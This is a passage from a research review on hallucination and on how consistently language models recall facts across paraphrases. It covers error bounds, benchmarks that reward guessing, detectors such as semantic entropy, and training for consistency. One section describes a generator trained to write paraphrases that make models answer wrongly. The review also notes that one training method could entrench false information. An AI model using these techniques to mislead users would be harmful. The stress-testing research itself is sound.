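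Berglund and colleagues' results fit the strict view, because training on 30 paraphrases of each fact left the correct name no more probable than a random one in the reversed statement. They also cite research on editing facts inside models, in which changes to one direction of a fact didn't carry over to the other. The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred would explain this failure to carry over.

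Ma and colleagues' model reversed about half of its facts without training on any reversed statements, and Lampinen and colleagues found some reversal when facts formed part of a larger structure. Both results are hard to explain if a model can recall A from B only after training in that direction.

The graded view also needs some revision, because success doesn't decline steadily with distance from the training sentence. Models failed to transfer facts between two copies of English with identical meanings, but used implanted claims to estimate bakery budgets. The predictions a model was trained to make and the tokens its sentences shared explain these results better than distance does. How abstractly a model has learned a fact therefore has to be described separately for wording, direction and language, and equal confidence across English paraphrases is evidence only about wording.

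The strict view avoids this complication, but it implies that GPT-4 didn't know who Tom Cruise's mother was, even though it could name her when asked.

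## Whether inconsistent confidence and hallucination have the same cause

When a model can't recall a fact because someone has reworded or reversed the question, it often gives a false answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Mahaut and colleagues argue that models need stable abstractions both to be equally confident across phrasings and to minimize hallucination. If so, many hallucinations are failures to recall facts the model has learned, and a consistency test should detect them. On a rival account, models hallucinate mainly about facts for which their training data had little or no evidence, and developers then reward them for guessing.

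The two accounts are hard to compare because researchers define "hallucination" differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted 91 papers by how they defined the term. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source text, and 4% as a response that contradicts itself.

### Hallucination as disagreement between paraphrases

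In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) argue that paraphrases of a question activate different pathways inside a model and so lead to different answers. To measure this, they paraphrase a prompt k times, take the model's most probable output each time, and calculate

PC@k = paraphrases that give the most common answer / k

If a model answers "Jupiter" to six of ten paraphrases and names other planets for the other four, PC@10 is at least 0.6. If all ten answers differ, PC@10 is 0.1.

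The study tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters. The pruned model was also trained to imitate a larger model.

| Parameters removed | Average agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 35.87 |
| 14.9% | 51.8% | 28.90 |
| 32.1% | 55.9% | 28.37 |
| 45.7% | 46.4% | 29.99 |
| 61.8% | 51.4% | 32.90 |

Removing a third of the parameters more than doubled agreement. Flouro and Chadwick conclude that much of the instability came from redundant pathways, which developers can remove without adding any knowledge.

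Two smaller tests, each with 50 prompts and ten paraphrases per prompt, give this conclusion little support. On arithmetic problems, the same pruning raised agreement only from 0.296 to 0.316. On factual questions, it lowered agreement from 0.440 to 0.232. Flouro and Chadwick suggest that the pruned model had collapsed onto stable but wrong answers, but such a collapse would raise agreement. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because they developed the pruning method at the company SparseTech and have a patent pending.

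The larger problem is that they count only unstable answers as hallucinations and call a stable false answer "incorrectness". After pruning, the model named the sun in answer to six of ten paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?", which by their definition is a mistake but not a hallucination. Hallucination and inconsistency are therefore linked partly by definition. Their tables report agreement and perplexity but not accuracy, so they can't be used to work out how many of a model's false answers are unstable, which still has to be measured.

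Models that answer correctly in some phrasings but not in others are better evidence for the first account. BERT-large did this for more than a third of the facts in ParaRel.

### From generating statements to classifying them

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech developed the second account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whether or not the model repeats them consistently, and prove that even a model trained to match error-free text will produce some.

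The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. A classification test draws half its items from valid training text and the other half at random from the errors. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

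The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in real text. It is small if the model is calibrated in this limited sense, and ordinary pretraining encourages such calibration.

A model can misclassify in two ways, and each leads to generated errors:

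- It accepts an error. The model must then generate that error with a probability above 1/E. The same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- It rejects a valid statement. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can't take up much of it, since each gets at most 1/E, so most of it goes to errors.

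A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01, it must generate false birthdays at least 18.7% of the time (0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01 = 0.187).

On this account, a model can avoid hallucinating. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because real text contains many answers. The theorem therefore applies to models after pretraining, and later training can reduce their errors but make their calibration worse.

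### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question. Suppose a training set has ten sentences about birthdays, seven of them about Einstein's and one each about three other people's. The singleton rate is 3 in 10. For birthdays, the bound is

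error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 1 million examples, the third term is much larger and the bound falls to about 8%.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the training examples concern someone mentioned only once, then about 20% of future questions will probably concern someone not mentioned at all. The singleton rate therefore estimates how much is missing from the training data. A model could reproduce every birthday that appeared once in that data and still hallucinate at the predicted rate, because its errors would be about people who never appeared in it.

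The bound therefore doesn't imply that a model will get a particular fact wrong if the fact appeared only once in training. Whether it does depends on how well the model retains a single exposure. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gain from each exposure faded as training continued. A fact that appears many times adds nothing to the singleton rate, which fits with models seldom getting country capitals wrong.

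The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, so it doesn't cover variation in wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact can be written in several ways. If a fact appears in ten wordings, a model that treats them as the same fact has ten examples of it, whereas a model that doesn't has one example each of ten unrelated statements. A model therefore gets the full benefit of repetition only if it can separate the fact from its wording, and in this respect the second account depends on the first.

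For facts missing from the data, abstraction doesn't help, as Zucchet and colleagues' model showed when it hallucinated about people it had never met.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is above

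L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. The company's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it scores slightly lower on accuracy.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't tell us how many hallucinations in released models result from those scores. Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models from late 2025 with the scoring rule written into each question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The models were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake, so bad incentives are not the only problem.

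### Why disagreement doesn't separate the accounts

Both accounts predict that models will sometimes give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If a model has no evidence about a birthday, its probability should spread over the whole year, so a small change in wording or sampling can change the date it gives.

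Such a model could still pass a test that compares confidence scores across phrasings, since it might give every date a probability of about 1/365 each time. A test that compares answers would flag it.

A more useful sign that a model has learned something about a fact is that it gives the right answer more often than guessing would. A model that picks dates at random has about an 8% chance of getting a person's birthday right at least once in 30 attempts. If a model gives the right date in five of the 30, it has probably learned something about that birthday, even though most of its answers are wrong.

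Partial learning fits both accounts. One mention of a fact might raise the probability of the right answer from almost nothing to 15%, still below that of a more common wrong answer. The hallucination and the inconsistency then have the same cause, whether we call it thin evidence or a fact that the model can't reach reliably.

### Errors that repeat

The best-known detector based on disagreement is semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues' measure of how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings:

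entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, the entropy estimated from these counts is 1.03, and the detector treats the answer as doubtful. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, whether they are right or wrong. So semantic entropy can't detect when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total errors.

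The researchers then tested how well detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) prompt | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
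| Trained probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, while samples for correct answers sometimes disagree, so the errors can look more certain than the correct answers. The other detectors don't compare samples, so their results are more informative. Even the probe was worse at detecting self-consistent errors than other errors. A model's confidence in these errors seems to resemble its confidence in facts it has learned.

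Neither account easily explains these errors, because unstable retrieval and calibrated guessing without evidence should both produce varied answers. The model may instead have learned a false claim that its training data often repeats. But when Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, which suggests that most of these errors aren't widely shared misconceptions. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model is five times larger and may have known more of the answers.

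Tan and colleagues also repeated each question in the same words, so some of the errors they call self-consistent might disappear when the question is reworded.

### Errors that a different prompt can correct

Kim and colleagues tested whether any equivalent prompt leads a model to the right answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with up to 30 paraphrases of each. They combined every paraphrase with each of three instructions to give only the answer and each of five sampling settings, for up to 450 attempts per question. In a second version, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

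They then sorted the questions that the model had answered wrongly in their original form.

| Kind of response | What happened across all the attempts | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | Never right, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

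Kim and colleagues count only the first two as hallucinations. They use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues, who mean wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time confabulates in Kim and colleagues' sense but not in Farquhar and colleagues'.

The 62% is weaker evidence than it seems that most hallucinations are failures to reach a known fact, because one right answer in hundreds of attempts is enough for an error to count as an illusion. In the median case, Gemma gave the right answer for 17% of the paraphrases and Llama for 13%. Some errors could count as illusions through luck, since 30 independent guesses, each with a 2% chance of being right, will include at least one right answer 45% of the time.

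Most of the sampling settings involve some randomness, so a right answer may come from drawing another sample rather than from changing the wording. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases gave away the answer, and found that a typical paraphrase barely changed the probability of the right answer. That rules out hints as the main explanation, but it also suggests that the right answer was usually about as probable under the original wording, so many illusions may be facts that the model has learned weakly in every wording.

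Still, the distinction predicts which errors are easier to correct. Taken together, the methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the illusions they flagged, compared with 4% of the confabulations. These methods used only the original question, not the paraphrase that had led to the right answer. Methods that add outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, as one would expect if the model lacked some of the facts.

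The last column of the table supports the argument about guessing. The original instructions, such as "Output only the answer", practically required a guess. When one instruction instead invited uncertainty, most confabulations became cases where the model answered at least once that it didn't know. Uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 34% under the answer-only instructions, although results varied widely between methods.

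Kim and colleagues built their question set to include every category and tested two fairly small models, so the percentages are not estimates of how common each kind of error is in ordinary use.

### Confidence in false answers

Most of this evidence concerns whether answers change, but *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) examines confidence. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both before and after they answered a question, how likely they were to be right. Two people sorted 200 wrong answers into knowledge gaps, flawed reasoning and hallucinated knowledge.

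Average confidence in the hallucinated answers was 0.837 beforehand and 0.758 afterwards, the highest of the three groups at both points. Kale concludes that confidence in hallucinations stays high. If so, a filter that rejects answers with low stated confidence will miss many hallucinations.

The definitions account for part of this result. An answer counted as hallucinated knowledge only if the model made something up confidently, and openly hedged answers counted as knowledge gaps. "Persistently" also means before and after answering, not across different wordings, so a model could be 80% confident at both points for one phrasing and 40% for another.

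Another part of the study compares the two accounts better. Kale translated English questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changing the wording but not the facts. Native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events, which English-language sources seldom cover. The table gives the calibration error for factual questions.

| Model and time of rating | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local facts in Marathi |
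|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation changed calibration error little for GPT-5.4 and moderately for Claude, while moving to local facts changed it a lot for both. This suggests that misplaced confidence comes mainly from thin evidence rather than from wording. But calibration error, like AUPRC, can stay steady while the scores for individual facts change. Kale also cautions that the two sets of Marathi questions differ in other ways besides how local they are.

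### How many errors a consistency test could find

Kalai and colleagues provide the most useful figures on this, although they ran their test to study incentives. They had four models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Readers can calculate how many answers were wrong from the published scores with and without a penalty for errors.

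| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Errors removed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 8% |

A simple agreement check caught between a third and two thirds of the errors on short factual questions, but it also discarded 8% to 27% of the right answers. More samples would catch more errors, but would probably discard more right answers too.

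These figures are for repeated questions, and none of the studies gives equivalents for reworded ones. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. If the right answer appears for 15% of paraphrases, ten paraphrases have about an 80% chance of including it, assuming independence. A test of that size could expose many illusions, which made up 62% of the errors in their set. It would also catch confabulations whenever the wrong answers differ, but the published shares don't separate these from confabulations that repeat the same wrong answer. Paraphrasing may have no advantage over repetition, since Wu and colleagues found that agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly less well than agreement across repetitions.

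None of these studies measured confidence on a representative set of hallucinations under several phrasings, so the share of hallucinations with unequal confidence is unknown.

Consistency tests may also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, far more than the other three models, and the check removed only a third of its remaining errors. One model is weak evidence, but Tan and colleagues similarly found that the errors larger models stop making are mostly the inconsistent ones.

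## Whether training for consistency improves what a model knows

Developers can train a model for consistency as well as test for it. If unequal confidence comes from poor abstraction, as Mahaut and colleagues believe, training a model to treat paraphrases alike should also improve its accuracy and help it use facts in new ways. But if training can make a model's answers agree without improving either, passing a consistency test doesn't show that the model has learned facts rather than wordings.

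### Penalising disagreement

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues continued the training of BERT-base with an added penalty for giving different answers to paraphrased patterns. For each pattern n, the model has a probability distribution Qₙ over the possible answers. The penalty compares these distributions for every pair of patterns, in both directions:

consistency loss = sum over pairs of [KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

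total loss = λ × consistency loss + hidden-word loss

The hidden-word loss is BERT's ordinary training objective, applied to the same patterns, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives "Showtime" a probability of 0.9 and "NBC" 0.1 with one pattern, and 0.5 each with another. This pair adds 0.88 to the consistency loss. Its contribution falls to 0 if both distributions become 0.9 and 0.1, or if both become 0.1 and 0.9. So this method trains a model directly for equal confidence, but the consistency loss doesn't depend on which answer is right.

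Elazar and colleagues trained on three relations from ParaRel and tested on 25 others. This training therefore included none of the test phrasings, although both sets used the same kind of short fill-in-the-blank pattern.

| Version of BERT-base | Correct with the standard pattern | Same answer for a pair of patterns | Correct with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
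| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Hidden-word loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

Training with both losses improved all three measures, but the ordinary loss alone produced almost half of the gain in consistency and most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty raised consistency by another 3.1 points and accuracy by another 0.5 points.

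With the consistency loss alone, the model gave the same answer across paraphrases far more often, but it was less accurate than a program that always gives the most common answer. This is the clearest evidence that training can produce consistent answers without knowledge. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, even the version trained with both losses did no better than the original BERT on original or paraphrased questions.

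More recent work has rewarded agreement in models that write out their answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement across paraphrases, without rewarding correct answers, raised accuracy on TriviaQA. These systems look up documents before answering, and different paraphrases can bring up different documents, so rewarding agreement may favour claims that several documents support. On a dataset not used in training, the trained systems were still more consistent than the untrained one, but their accuracy was about the same. The gain on TriviaQA may not carry over to models that answer from their weights alone, because they have no documents to draw on.

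### Reducing the influence of the template

A model may also give inconsistent answers because a particular wording makes some answers more probable, whatever the question is about. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that BERT-large, after ordinary tuning, named the right object 12.8% of the time even when the subject was hidden, as in "The official language of [blank] is [blank]".

The researchers trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the likely answers when the subject or object of a statement was hidden. They also combined its predictions for each statement with its predictions for versions that began "It is true that" and "It is false that", giving the "false" version a negative weight.

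The researchers tuned the model on one template per relation and tested it on templates it had not seen in tuning. Some came from ParaRel and others from ParaTrex, a larger set of paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 that includes unusually short and long ones. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

| BERT-large | Ordinary tuning | UniArk |
|---|---|---|
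| F1, template used in tuning | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| F1, ParaTrex | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| F1, ParaRel | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Same answer for a pair of templates, ParaTrex | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| Same answer for a pair of templates, ParaRel | 65.2% | 71.3% |

UniArk made the model more accurate on new wordings but not on the familiar one, so it probably improved access to facts the model already had. The model also almost stopped guessing the right answer when the subject was hidden, so it can't have become more consistent just by giving the most common answer for each relation.

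Yang and colleagues then added paraphrased templates to the training, with a penalty similar to Elazar and colleagues'. Consistency on ParaRel rose only from 71.3% to 71.8% with one paraphrase, 71.9% with two and 71.8% with five. But UniArk had already made the model less dependent on the template, so these results don't show how much paraphrases would have helped ordinary tuning. The experiment also concerned facts the model had learned earlier, whereas varied text made a large difference when models first learned facts about invented people.

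### Noise in place of paraphrases

*Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaPael, a method meant to teach a model new facts without having to paraphrase every new document. LaPael changes the model's activations instead of the text.

They first had a language model paraphrase a separate set of sentences. They then added small networks to the early layers of Vicuna 7B and trained them to imitate the effect of those paraphrases on its activations:

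new activation = h × (1 − m + m × z)

Here h is the original activation, z is random noise whose distribution depends on the text, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise to apply. If z is 1.2 and m is 0.5, the activation rises by 10%. The training pushes m towards 0 for names, since changing those could change the fact.

The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna on new documents with these networks in place, so that the same sentence produced slightly different activations each time. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the correct answer. The first two columns are for short sentences that GPT-4 wrote from the test questions, and the last two are for Wikipedia articles about events and films of 2024.

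| Training | SQuAD sentences | ArchivalQA sentences | Articles on films | Articles on events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 13.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.3% | 62.6% | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with paraphrases | 68.5% | 64.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random noise | 68.3% | 61.9% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| LaPael | 72.5% | 68.4% | 16.3% | 15.3% |

LaPael did better than paraphrasing on these two sets of sentences and about as well on a third. However, the training sentences were very close to the questions. For "Who was the Super Bowl 50 MVP?", the sentence was "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller." When the model had to learn from articles instead, accuracy was much lower, and random noise worked almost as well as LaPael. Some of the benefit may come from adding any noise to the activations rather than from imitating paraphrases.

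These results measure accuracy, not consistency, because Kang and colleagues didn't compare answers to several wordings of each question. They also caution that LaPael may make a model lose some of its earlier knowledge, and that looking facts up still works better.

### Keeping an answer when the context changes

More recent methods test whether a model still recalls newly learned facts when the prompt changes. In January 2026, *Illusions of Confidence?* introduced structure-aware training, which aims to keep a model's answer the same whatever text comes before the question.

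They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had failed to answer correctly and taught it those facts with 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers. They then made two copies of the model. The first stayed fixed and received only the question. The second received a passage before the question, containing either related information or ordinary web text, and they trained it to match the first copy's answers:

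loss = average KL(answers to the question alone ‖ answers to the passage and question)

They compared this with two simpler methods, using the same misleading peers and sources as in their earlier tests.

| Training | Question alone | Misleading peers | Misleading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions and answers based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
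| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The researchers report that the method reduced brittleness by about 30%. This seems to mean percentage points, since average accuracy in the misleading contexts was 60.6% with the method, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% with the simpler ones. When the model received the question alone, its accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with the method than with paraphrase training. So the method made the model keep its answers more often, but hardly increased the number of facts it learned.

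Even after training on thousands of paraphrases, the model in the second row answered only 20.1% of questions correctly when simulated peers gave wrong answers, compared with 92.4% otherwise.

The training passages didn't include misleading peers, so the model handled a kind of context it had not seen in this training. But it could have done so by learning to ignore whatever came before the question, because the loss rewards giving the same answer after every passage, even one that gives good reason to change it. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to make false information resistant to correction.

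Structure-aware training used 30,000 examples on top of the paraphrase training, and the comparison doesn't include a model given the same amount of other training. It also leaves out the neighbour-consistency score, which would have helped show whether the model had connected the new facts to related ones.

### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may be too easy for a model to learn much from. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write harder ones. In the first stage, they rewarded it for paraphrases that kept the meaning of a question and differed from one another. In the second, they rewarded paraphrases that made another model answer wrongly. They gave no reward for any paraphrase that a judge model classified as changing the meaning.

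The generator can also earn this reward by changing the meaning in ways the judge misses. People who checked a sample of its paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions found that 83% kept the meaning, while the judge had accepted 87% across the whole dataset.

One of these paraphrases was enough to make Qwen2.5 3B fail on 40% of the SimpleQuestions items it had originally answered correctly, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Newer and larger models may therefore gain less from such training.

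Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the generated paraphrases, each paired with the right answer. They tested it on other questions from SimpleQuestions and on PopQA, with up to eight paraphrases per question. The table gives results on paraphrases generated by DeepSeek-V3, which was not used to make the training paraphrases.

| Share of correct answers | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
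|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over paraphrases | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

The model became much more likely to answer every paraphrase of a question correctly, but less likely to answer at least one correctly. The same happened with paraphrases from the three other generators Yu and colleagues tried. They conclude that training made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer, and did not mainly add knowledge.

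*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes that a model knows a fact if it assigns the right answer a high probability under at least one reasonable wording, and that an average over wordings measures robustness. By that definition, the last row suggests that the model knew slightly less after training. But a model that repeats one guess across wordings has fewer chances to be right by luck than one that varies its guesses, so the drop could reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost knowledge.

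The gains may also have come from fine-tuning the model to learn which answers are common for each type of question, such as "English" for the language of a film. The model would then give the same answer to every paraphrase and be right more often, without learning anything about the individual films. Hiding the subject of each question, as Yang and colleagues did, would help to check this.

Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one. They didn't fine-tune another copy on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases, so the harder wordings may have contributed little to the gains. Elazar and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and found that ordinary training accounted for almost half of the improvement in consistency.

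### Controls that would show a real gain

A fair experiment would give two copies of a model the same facts and the same amount of training, but train only one for consistency. If that copy did better, the next step would be to test how far the improvement extended.

The test should include kinds of rewording that were absent from training. Using a different paraphrase generator helps, but two generators with similar instructions may make similar changes. It would be stricter to train the model on changes of vocabulary, for example, and test it on idioms, unusual word order and translations. People would need to check that the test phrasings kept the original meaning.

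Reversed and implied questions would test whether the model had learned more than a set of equivalent phrasings. Kang and colleagues wrote their short training sentences partly to avoid the reversal curse, so their best results are weak evidence about reversed questions. When O'Neill and colleagues extended training on repeated statements to 192 steps, accuracy stayed high on recall and paraphrased questions. It did not consistently improve on implied questions, which required applying a fact, combining it with others or reasoning about a counterfactual.

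Marking these questions leniently could hide much of the difference between a model that can use a fact precisely and one that can't. Counting approximately correct answers raised the scores of O'Neill and colleagues' models by 26 to 28 points after training on repeated statements, but by only 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

The test should also include false statements, to check that the model still doubts them. If training raised the model's confidence to 0.90 for every phrasing of "*Homeland* premiered on Showtime" and for the same phrasings with "NBC", its confidence would be consistent but would no longer distinguish the right network from the wrong one. For newly taught facts, the false statements should include plausible claims about people and things absent from the training data, since a model can learn to answer confidently about those too.
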